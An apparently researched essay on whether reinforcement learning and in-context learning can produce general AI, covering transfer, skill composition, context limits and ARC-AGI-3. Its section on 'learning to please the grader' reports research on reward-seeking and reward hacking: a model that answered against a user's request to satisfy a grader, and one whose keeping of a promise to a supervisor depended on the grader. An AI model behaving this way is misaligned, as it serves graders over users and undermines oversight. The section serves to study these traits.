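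Cheng and colleagues also tested whether training lets a model solve more problems or just solve the same ones more reliably. They gave the models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Most often, the trained model did better on the first attempt but solved fewer problems overall than the model it started from, especially in maths. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, training on maths raised the share solved on one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Meta's result for 16 attempts is encouraging but doesn't rule out losses that appear only after hundreds.

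In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found that more compute brought predictable gains even without a language model. They trained agents from scratch in two video games and ranked them with Elo scores, as in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 points in one game and 241 in the other, which on the usual Elo scale means the stronger agent would win about four times out of five. The team used small experiments to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times more compute. But average game scores didn't follow a smooth trend, and in one game larger models were temporarily worse. The team argues against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments, which is a reason for caution about applying results from maths to office work.

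### What has happened since the forecasts

Few companies say how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. The available figures are based on different measures, but they suggest that reinforcement learning's share of compute has grown quickly.

| Model | What is known | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute | Khatri and colleagues |
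| Grok 4 | About as much as pretraining | xAI's launch chart, as read by Ord |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 4,864 chips in the largest job, 4,096 of them generating attempts; pretraining used about 8,000 chips of an earlier type | Microsoft AI |

Digital Applied (2026) quotes the coding company Cursor as saying that it used more compute on its model Composer 1.5 after pretraining than the base model's pretraining had taken. Microsoft's chip counts don't allow a similar comparison because the company doesn't give the total running time of its reinforcement learning.

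Ord ended his second analysis by suggesting that developers might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. That was too pessimistic as a forecast of AI progress in general, because models have improved greatly since then. Microsoft AI lists scores of 97.0% for its own model and 99.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the 2025 AIME, the competition Ord used, which leaves almost no room for further gains. Models have also made large gains on harder tests, such as the long computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

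His estimate of the gains from reinforcement learning compute alone could still be about right, because companies improved several other things at the same time. Meta rebuilt its pretraining and says it can now match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. It also built a mode in which several agents work on a problem in parallel. Reinforcement learning methods have improved too, so the same compute produces larger gains. Companies also bought more and better environments.

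The industry analysts AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) give most of the credit to reinforcement learning and wrote in January that major gains were coming from increasing its compute. They may be right, but comparing the test scores of finished models can't settle it. A developer would have to train copies of one pretrained model with different amounts of reinforcement learning, then test them with the same thinking time on a wide range of work. Cursor came close to the training half of that experiment when it built Composer 1.5 from the same pretrained model as Composer 1, using 20 times more reinforcement learning. Leading companies often keep confidential the training curves that would help answer the question.

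## Whether skills trained on checkable tasks carry over to other work

More compute makes a model better at the tasks it practises, but no company can have its model practise every lawsuit, election and laboratory job. Whether this kind of training can lead to AGI therefore depends on how far the benefits spread. They might carry over to:

- new problems of the same kind, such as maths questions the model hasn't seen
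- other fields, as when practice at maths improves programming
- work nobody can score, such as advising a campaign or deciding what a young company should do next.

Optimists need skills learned on checkable tasks to carry over to work nobody can score, because much knowledge work is of that kind. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that this was already happening to a substantial degree, though he gave no measurements. He compared it with the early days of pretraining. GPT-1, which he remembers as trained on fan fiction, was poor at predicting other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model could continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression nobody had taught it. He expects broader training to do the same for reinforcement learning, as companies move from maths contests to code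 and then to many other tasks.

The comparison has a weakness, because training environments leave out work that nobody can score, no matter how many environments a company builds. GPT-2's training data came from the web, which contains text about politics, business and law, so it included examples of nearly everything people later asked the model to write about. Amodei was 90% confident of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, but his one fundamental uncertainty was about tasks that are hard to score, such as planning a Mars mission, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel.

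### Does practice add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Even within maths, researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a given problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves each 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one 80% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 40%, but its pass@100 has fallen from 99.4% to 50%. The model is much more useful, even though it can now solve only one of the problems.

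Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but in maths the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. Results for programming and visual problems were similar. On the Minerva maths test, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than the trained version.

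A model can guess the right answer to a maths problem, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On the 2024 AIME, the original model had produced at least one sound solution to five of the six hard problems they could judge. They also checked the trained model's solutions to only two problems, and found that the original model was already likely to produce them. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k well above the original model's.

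If this held in general, environments could only make a model more reliable at what pretraining had already taught it. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggested that more training, better exploration or agents acting over many steps might achieve more.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that a falling pass@k can also hide real gains. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's attempts more alike, which can make it fail other problems it used to solve. The team trained a 7-billion-weight maths model on about 7,500 problems, going through them 20 times. Between the 5th and 20th rounds, pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from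 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

During this decline, the model learned to solve some problems that the original had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. GRPO can't learn from a problem when every attempt fails, so the team used a rule that still makes the failed attempts less probable.

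These gains are small. The team's final method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30, and it roughly matched the original model on three other tests. The original model might also have solved some of the new problems with more attempts, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that they tested models after too little training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training favours solutions the model already finds often, which can narrow its range, but that longer training encourages exploration and widens it again. Chen and colleagues saw the opposite, with the harm appearing in later rounds. But they reused the same 7,500 problems, and a long run with fresh problems might turn out differently.

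The clearest evidence of new abilities comes from tasks the original model almost never solves. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images had to find its way through mazes. The original model solved none of the mazes with at least five steps and two turns, even with 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes. It also solved some mazes with six and seven steps, although no training maze had more than five.

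*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes an even more controlled test. The researchers pretrained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen. After reinforcement learning that scored only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts.

*KARL* (2026) reports that an agent trained to search for information did better with its best of two attempts than the original model did with its best of 16. This is a large practical improvement, but 16 attempts may be too few to settle the dispute, because Yue and colleagues' original models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained ones.

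Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will succeed about once in 27,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is under 1%. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem more than a third of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

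Studies of the models' internals haven't resolved the question either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and present at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed a model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Both can be true, since a model could gain new features without changing how it represents those errors.

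### Combining skills

Jobs rarely call for one skill at a time, so a general worker has to combine skills in new ways. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented functions that transform strings of text. The model first learned each function separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations of functions then taught it to handle combinations it hadn't seen, including longer ones. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

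But a model that practised only single functions became excellent at them and still couldn't combine them, according to Yuan and colleagues. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics. After practising two skills, models often scored above 69% on each but failed most problems that needed both.

Developers can respond by training models on combined problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. After training on these two-part problems, models attempted three-part ones. Their average accuracy is shown below.

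| Model size (weights) | Practised single problems | Practised two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks improved the individual skills, but practising the individual skills helped much less with combined tasks. The paper recommends that agent developers favour checkable multi-step tasks over isolated drills.

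What the model learned before reinforcement learning matters too. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) taught a model with a billion weights the basic skills first and then used reinforcement learning to combine them. The model reached 36.9% on the hardest kind of new problem, compared with 10.5% for one that had only imitated worked combinations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that knew the basic skills also needed to have seen some two-part examples before reinforcement learning could extend two-part reasoning to longer chains. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

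Problems that need a new approach are harder still. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs that simulate objects moving in boxes. Its score rose from near zero to 60–70% on new combinations, such as a moving box with gravity, but stayed near zero when the motion was qualitatively different. *OMEGA* also reports accuracy near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

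Patel objected that every job mixes predefined skills differently. These experiments suggest that a model can learn a general ability to combine skills, which is encouraging for the companies, but that it needs separate practice at combining them. The best evidence that this ability transfers between tasks comes from made-up string functions.

### From maths to programming and conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured how far gains spread between fields. They trained copies of one pretrained model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies practised questions with known answers, and a checker scored their responses. Another practised open-ended chat and was scored by a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between answers. This reward model was never given a correct answer. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the last two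 columns, measure how often a judge prefers the model's replies to those of a reference model.

| Practice | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, with a checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, with a checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Chat, with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

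Maths practice raised the model's programming score by 24 points, although the training set contained almost no programming. It also made the model much better at conversation, so practice on checkable tasks helps with work that has no checkable answers. But the gain in conversation levelled off well below the gain from chat practice, and more checkable questions didn't raise it. An existing model trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks, which is about the same as the model that practised only maths.

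Oddly, training on chat improved maths almost as much as training on maths did. One explanation is that training with any of these rewards mainly got a raw pretrained model to work through questions carefully, which would fit the view that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities. Yin and colleagues suggest instead that the reward model may have learned, to some extent, to recognise correct reasoning. They rule out better formatting as the cause because reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%.

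Both conversation tests used another language model as the judge and scored only single replies, which are very different from running a project. The experiment also started from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. A leading model has already made these easy gains, so training it on another thousand environments may improve its other work less.

### What the strongest models can do

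GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which makes it hard to argue that reinforcement learning leaves models stuck with familiar strategies, as the small models in *OMEGA* seemed to be. Companies don't reveal how much reinforcement learning contributed compared with pretraining or running many agents at once. Because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, these results show that practice can carry over to new problems of the same kind much further than most people expected.

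Progress has been slower on work that is harder to score. None of the models tested at Epoch AI met its standard for employees, and agents doing office work in a browser seldom noticed their own mistakes. This looks like the partial success that Amodei described to Patel as the pessimistic case, in which models master everything checkable and many of those skills generalise, but models still can't do some of the remaining work. Since scores on hard-to-check work are still rising, he may be right that the gap will close.

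Amodei told Patel that a model trained with a short context may get worse when used with a longer one. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel took this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't necessarily prepare a model for long ones. He asked how practice at office tasks could then prepare an agent to build a business as well as Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart.

Patel conceded that he might be reading too much into the remark, and he probably was, because Amodei was talking about how much text a model handles at once, not how long a project lasts. An agent can read a million tokens to answer a question in a minute, or work on a project for a month in short sessions, keeping notes between them. Microsoft's practice of lengthening its model's attempts in stages is better evidence for Patel, since this would have been unnecessary if skill at short attempts had carried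 over fully to longer ones. The maze and three-part maths results show some transfer to tasks slightly longer than those in training, but nobody has shown transfer from tasks that last hours to projects that last years.

### Rewards that don't need an answer key

Companies could rely less on transfer if they could score more kinds of work directly. Rubrics extend training to memos and legal drafts, but an expert has to write criteria for each task. A reward model can score any reply without such criteria. Yin and colleagues found that even small reward models work, with the 3 and 4 billion weight versions doing as well on Arena-Hard as the 8 billion one. But a reward model learns only which answers people preferred when they read them. Neither it nor a rubric written by lawyers can show whether a legal memo would win the case.

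Ordinary text is another source of scores. In Li, Li and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, the model reads the start of a passage, reasons about what follows, and gets a reward if it correctly predicts the next segment. Nobody has to build an environment or write an answer key, because the passage contains the answer. The team reports a gain of 4.6% from continuing to pretrain a model with 8 billion weights this way, and a further 3.4% when they then applied standard reinforcement learning.

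Using reinforcement learning to train models to predict the next passage of a text could make it nearly as broad as pretraining, although it takes far more compute per page because the model has to write out its reasoning before each prediction. It could also help with subjects that have no simulator, such as elections, because there are plenty of books about them. But a model that predicts the next paragraph of a campaign memoir is learning what the author wrote, which may differ from what would have won more votes.

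### Learning to please the grader

A model that scores well in thousands of environments may have learned to solve problems in general, or it may have learned to work out what each grader rewards and produce that. Researchers call the second habit reward-seeking. It does not require reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed grader. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but does the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably notice.

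*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number, while stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Models may distrust claims in a prompt, so the team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented articles and papers. One copy of a model learned that graders reward a certain coding style, while the developer's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The team made the two preferences conflict because a model that had heard only about the grader might adopt the style believing that users wanted it too. The team then measured the grader gap, which is how often the first copy uses the style minus how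 often the second copy does. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that followed the developer instead of the grader would have a negative gap.

The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, but it stayed small when the articles set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. The habit also affected honesty in one test, where a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. This belief made little difference to the early version.

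To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to an open model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to reward-hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such change when it applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

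Theory suggests that the variety of training environments could matter. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 rollouts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn a reward every time. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each such trick can be rewarded in only 100 rollouts, while a strategy that works everywhere can be rewarded in all 100,000. Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts very rare. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a more general framework for measuring which traits training strengthens. They want to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common so that developers can address the causes.

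The argument about variety also supports Amodei's hope, because general problem-solving works across varied tasks too. Variety puts narrow tricks at a disadvantage, but it doesn't determine which general strategy a model learns. As long as the graders are accurate, a model that tries to do the job well and one that tries to satisfy the grader will get the same scores, so training does little to favour either.

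They can differ when nobody is scoring the work, and that is the kind of work optimists need the training to improve. A reward-seeking model could still learn quickly, since working out what an unfamiliar manager wants from a few hints is a valuable skill. But a human-like learner also has to judge its own results, and this model would judge them by what it expects someone to approve. In Patel's scenario for 2027, the developer uses the user's approval to decide which experience to train into the base model. An agent editing his podcast could get that approval every week by learning what Patel likes, without learning what keeps his audience watching.

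## Whether learning within the context window can stand in for learning on the job

An agent that edits Patel's podcast has to learn what he likes before it can win his approval. If its weights are fixed, it can learn this only from its context. Amodei thinks in-context learning may be enough for most jobs. Critics doubt that a context window can hold months of experience, or that a model can understand something truly new by reading about it there. Several tests published in 2026 provide evidence about these doubts.

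### Amodei's case

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that two existing methods might be enough to reach a "country of geniuses". One is broad training, which gives a model far more knowledge than any employee brings to a first day at work. He said models already know more than he does about samurai, baseball and electronics. The other is in-context learning, which he considers somewhat weaker and shorter-lived than learning on the job, though he pointed out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He also saw a good chance that Anthropic or another company would solve continual learning within a year or two.

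Amodei's main evidence was programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a large codebase, but Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the code is not among the main complaints about Claude Code. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase is a written memory of the project. Amodei thought this supported his case, because if reading the code gives a model what the engineer had to learn, the model has done that learning in its context.

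Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest that in-context learning will work best in jobs where people write most things down. Patel also mentioned a 2025 study in which experienced developers, working on code they knew well, felt faster with AI but were about 20% less productive. It measured the effect of much weaker models on people's output, so it is poor evidence about what a model can learn from a codebase today.

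For the podcast, Amodei imagined an AI editor that watches the old episodes, reads what the audience wrote about them, studies the history of edits and asks the staff questions. He guessed there was about an even chance that such an AI would match an editor with six months' experience within one to three years. A company could collect much of the material he listed before the agent starts, but the agent would still have to work out from it why one cut was better than another.

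### How much experience fits

In 2025 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and timelines, calculated that at 30,000 tokens a day, a context of 15 million tokens would cover 500 days of work. He thought that was more than enough time for someone new to a job to learn how to do it.

His daily figure is close to Patel's estimate of how much language a person takes in, which is 2,000 words an hour, or 32,000 words over 16 waking hours. At that rate, someone working eight hours a day for 125 working days, or about six months, would take in 2 million words on the job. That is roughly 2.7 million tokens, less than three times the million-token window Amodei described.

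Video takes far more tokens than text. Patel counts an hour of video as about a million tokens, so an editor who spent the same 1,000 working hours watching footage would take in about a billion. Nesov said his estimate applied only to work done mostly in text.

At 320 kilobytes per token, Llama 3 70B would need about 860 gigabytes of memory for six months of text and 4.8 terabytes for Nesov's 15 million tokens. The billion tokens of video would need 320 terabytes. Nesov noted that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, has about 14 terabytes of fast memory, and that a planned successor would have 147 terabytes. At 15 million tokens per user, the current rack could hold the data for only two users at a time. Software can move the data to cheaper storage while an agent is idle, but a working agent would still occupy a lot of expensive hardware.

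Patel doubted that context windows would grow this much. He said they went from 2,000 tokens in 2020 to 128,000 in 2023, then stayed in roughly the same range for about two years. People also found that models got worse at using their context as it filled up. Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on long contexts, then find room for the working data when customers use the models.

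Nesov faced a similar objection that models of the time could make good use of only a few hundred thousand tokens. He answered that reinforcement learning could teach them to use more. He also thought perfect recall was unnecessary, because a person who read a book a year ago has forgotten the words but may still have the skills they learned from it.

### Storage and learning

Patel argues that the context window is also an extravagant place to keep experience. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, and it learned them from 15 trillion tokens. That leaves

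$$\frac{70\times 10^{9}\times 16}{15\times 10^{12}} \approx 0.075$$

bits of storage in the weights for each token of training text. For each token in its context, the model keeps 320 kilobytes, or about 2.6 million bits, which is 35 million times as much.

The 320 kilobytes per token come from the model's 80 layers, each of which stores eight pairs of vectors for every token. Each vector holds 128 numbers of two bytes each, so the total across all layers is 327,680 bytes. This store, called the KV cache, means the model doesn't have to process the whole text again each time it writes another token.

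The ratio is a good measure of how much memory the context takes up, but it overstates how much the model has learned. Software could recompute the whole cache from the text and the weights, so the cache adds no information to them. Picking one token out of Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so a million tokens of text contain at most about 2 megabytes of information. The cache takes up some 320 gigabytes more, and it is stored only because reusing it is faster than recomputing it.

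The figure of 0.075 bits per token is an average. The weights store almost nothing about most individual sentences and a great deal about patterns that recur across billions of them. Similarly, after six months a good editor has forgotten most of Patel's comments, but she has formed a judgement from them that she can apply to the next episode. A model with every comment in its context may still not have formed that judgement, and if it hasn't, more memory won't help.

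### The linear algebra argument

In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that real understanding has to be in the weights. He imagines a developer who removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training data. The developer trains a model on the rest and then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not take the subject further or answer hard questions that the books don't cover.

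His reason is that the concepts build on one another. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line. To understand that definition, a reader has to know how a matrix acts on a vector, and before that, what a matrix is. A student who opens the book at the eigenvector chapter is as lost as the model. But several weeks of study change her brain, and eventually she can read that chapter easily, whereas reading the book doesn't change the model's weights.

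The model also has a limited number of steps in which to make sense of what it reads. Language models are mostly transformers, networks that pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. If $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is what the network has computed about token $t$ by layer $\ell$, then

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = f_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big).$$

A layer can use any earlier token, but only what the layer below it has computed about that token. Suppose the network needs 30 layers to process the definition of a matrix. Only layers above the 30th can then use that result to process matrix multiplication, and only still higher layers can build on that to process eigenvectors. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, which limits how many concepts it can build on one another this way, however many textbooks are in its context.

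Critics replied that a model can get around this limit by writing. Each token it writes goes back into the bottom layer, so what the top layers computed can affect the lower ones. With 80 layers and 1,000 written tokens, a chain of reasoning can have up to 80,000 steps. The model could work out what a matrix does, write an explanation in terms it already knows, and rely on that explanation when it gets to eigenvectors. One critic suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its early layers, and to try a different passage when one isn't helping.

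Byrnes answered that the model's reasoning is only more text in the context. The textbooks already contain careful explanations by people who understood the subject. If the model can't make sense of those, he sees no reason it should make sense of its own, because the same unchanged weights process both. If a student could send her notes back in time to herself before the course, he argues, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the material. Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle carry out any computation by writing down the steps, but he thinks it could do so without understanding them.

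This disagreement depends on how many layers a model needs to take in a new concept once it has a good explanation. If it needs five, an 80-layer model can take in a chain of 16 concepts, and a first linear algebra course probably reaches eigenvectors in fewer than that. If it needs 30, the model can take in only two. Neither Byrnes nor his critics estimated this number, and it may differ a lot between concepts.

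Another participant asked what would happen if the first layer could read the last layer's full output for the previous token. At present, the first layer gets back only the chosen token, which carries about 17 bits. A sceptic could object that the fixed weights would still not encode the new concepts. The optimist replied that they wouldn't need to, because the weights would act as a rule for learning and the understanding would build up in the network's activations, the temporary values it computes as it runs. If that is possible, the main obstacle is not the fixed weights, and the question is how much information a model loses by passing on only the chosen tokens.

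The critic who defended written reasoning agreed that current models are bad at learning this way, and he ended the exchange slightly less confident. But he doubted that automating AI research would require such deep new concepts, since models already have the knowledge of statistics, programming and machine learning that the field uses.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Byrnes's argument was originally about imitation. He says a model that learns to predict what people write can't pick up their ability to keep learning. A mathematician's papers show the results of her learning, but her brain changed between papers in ways she never wrote down. To predict the later papers from the earlier ones, a model with fixed weights would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes within its activations.

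Amodei could accept this, because he doesn't rely on imitation alone. But Byrnes also makes a stronger claim that covers reinforcement learning on verifiable outcomes. He thinks the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm would know after millions of updates is to run those updates on real weights, so a model with fixed weights can't reach the same result, however it was trained.

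If the stronger claim is right, the companies' bet fails, because no amount of practice in environments would give a model human-like learning within its context. But reinforcement learning doesn't have to reproduce the way a brain learns. It rewards whatever works, which could be an untidy method of taking notes, testing them and rewriting them. Byrnes makes a good case that a fixed network can't imitate millions of weight updates. To rule out every other method of learning in context, he relies on the network's limited depth, and that argument depends on the number nobody has estimated.

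Contrary to Amodei, he concludes that a sealed data centre full of models with fixed weights and very long contexts could not spend the equivalent of a century inventing new fields of science. His claim doesn't cover systems that keep updating their weights.

Byrnes supports this by noting that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that models do worse on unusual private codebases, and that mathematicians at the time seemed to agree that models had not produced useful new concepts. He wrote this before GPT-6 solved Millennium Prize problems, so the last observation is weaker evidence now. It is still some evidence, because he had always allowed that models can do a great deal by combining concepts they already have. This allowance also makes his view hard to test on ordinary models, which have read about nearly everything.

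The argument may not matter much for many jobs. Patel's taste in clips is hard to describe, but it probably involves only concepts that appear many times in a model's training data. A firm's private software is more like linear algebra, because it has hundreds of parts that depend on one another.

### A model that had never seen a computer program

Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on text from before 1931, is the closest anyone has come to running Byrnes's experiment. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) collected 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of compute.

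Nobody had written a program for a digital computer by 1930, so the team tested whether such models could learn Python from examples. They gave the HumanEval problems to pairs of vintage and modern models trained with increasing amounts of compute. Each model's context included a few randomly chosen Python functions. The team counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct.

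The modern models were trained on code from the web and did far better, but even they solved only about a quarter of the problems at best. The vintage models improved slowly but steadily with more training compute. All their correct answers were either simple one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places along the alphabet. The model had to write the function that decodes the message, and it succeeded by changing one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood the idea of an inverse function.

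Byrnes would expect results this weak. Optimists can point to the improvement with scale, but this doesn't refute him, because bigger models usually also have more layers.

The experiment also leaves out what his critics rely on. The models wrote their programs without reasoning at length first, and nobody had used reinforcement learning to teach them to study unfamiliar material. They saw a few examples instead of a textbook. The talkie model is also small by current standards. Llama 3 70B has about five times as many weights and learned from nearly 60 times as many tokens, so it took roughly 300 times as much compute to train.

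Scanning software makes many mistakes when it turns old printed pages into text. In the team's tests, training on its raw output was only 30% as efficient as training on text that people had transcribed, though simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Poor text can't explain most of the gap in Python, because talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and number skills. Some modern text also got past the filters, since talkie's output includes a few facts about the Second World War and the United Nations. But if much code had leaked into the training data, the model would presumably have written better programs.

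In April the team said it was training a model at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it in the summer. It also estimated that it could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to match the model behind the first ChatGPT. Another group trained a model with 7 billion weights on text up to 1913. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that bits per byte, which are higher when a model predicts text less well, rose on text from after each model's cutoff date by 30% for the group's own model and 41% for talkie. These figures show how unfamiliar later writing is to such models, but a test of learning would have to measure how much they improve after reading some of it.

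A better test of Byrnes's claim would use a much larger vintage model that had learned to reason by practising on the mathematics of its own time. Researchers could then give it a programming textbook and let it write millions of tokens of notes and exercises before the exam. Linear algebra itself wouldn't work as the subject, because mathematicians were using matrices long before 1930.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

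ARC-AGI-3 tests a different kind of learning, in which the model has no textbook and must learn by trying things. It consists of 135 simple games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, the games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity. Most take a person a few minutes. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two finished.

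The test measures how much experience a player needs, counted in actions. If a fairly good human player finishes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}.$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels carry more weight, since they combine rules from earlier ones. To save money, the testers stop a model after about five times as many actions as a person needs. A level finished at that limit earns about 4%. The best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% in March 2026, so they were making almost no progress beyond the easy opening levels.

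The paper linked these scores to a general limit, arguing that models can reason only about subjects their training covers, whereas people can also reason about subjects they don't know. Byrnes made a similar argument the same month. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Later scores depend heavily on what the model can keep in its context. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes, while in the adapted setup it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both. For the November models, the standard scores come from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

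| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.7% |

The standard setup is much like Patel's saxophone class, in which each pupil leaves notes for the next. Working from notes, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, so more thinking made up for some of what the notes left out. In the adapted setup, where it kept its own earlier thinking, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort, learning almost every game with no change to its weights. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official setup in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes this to the setup discarding the model's reasoning after each action.

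So Patel is right that notes lose something important, but for these games, keeping more of the context remedied that without changing the weights.

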